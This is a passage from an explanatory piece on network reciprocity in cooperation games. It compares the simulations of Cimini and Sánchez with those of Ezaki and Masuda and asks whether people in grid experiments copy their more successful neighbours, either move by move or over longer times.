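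Cimini and Sánchez may have found no network effect from learning because they tested conditions where the effect is weak. Their artificial networks gave players ten neighbours on average, and the two sets of payoffs they report have ratios of 3 and 5. Ezaki and Masuda would expect little benefit from a fixed network under those conditions. However, Cimini and Sánchez say that their results hold for other payoffs and numbers of links, so other differences between the two models may also matter.

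### Could people imitate over longer times?

Defenders of the imitation models could reply that comparing single moves, as these experiments do, is a poor way to detect copying. A player in a simulation has one fixed strategy, while a person can vary their moves from round to round. People might ignore a neighbour's latest payoff but gradually adopt the general habits of those who do well, such as being cooperative at work.

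The simulations by Cimini and Sánchez give this reply some support. Once every ten rounds, their players copied a neighbour's probability of cooperating rather than its last move. Changing that interval affected how long the population took to settle but not the kind of outcome it reached. Slow imitation could therefore still give clusters an advantage, if people compare payoffs when they choose whom to copy.

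The experiments offer little evidence that people copy their more successful neighbours. The students' choices fitted best-neighbour imitation better as the game went on, but defection also became more common, which improves the fit automatically. None of the grid experiments had more than 58 consecutive rounds with fixed neighbours, so we can't learn much from them about habits that form over months or years. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) points out that nobody had documented whether players behaved like the imitators in the models, even in the rings where cooperation lasted.
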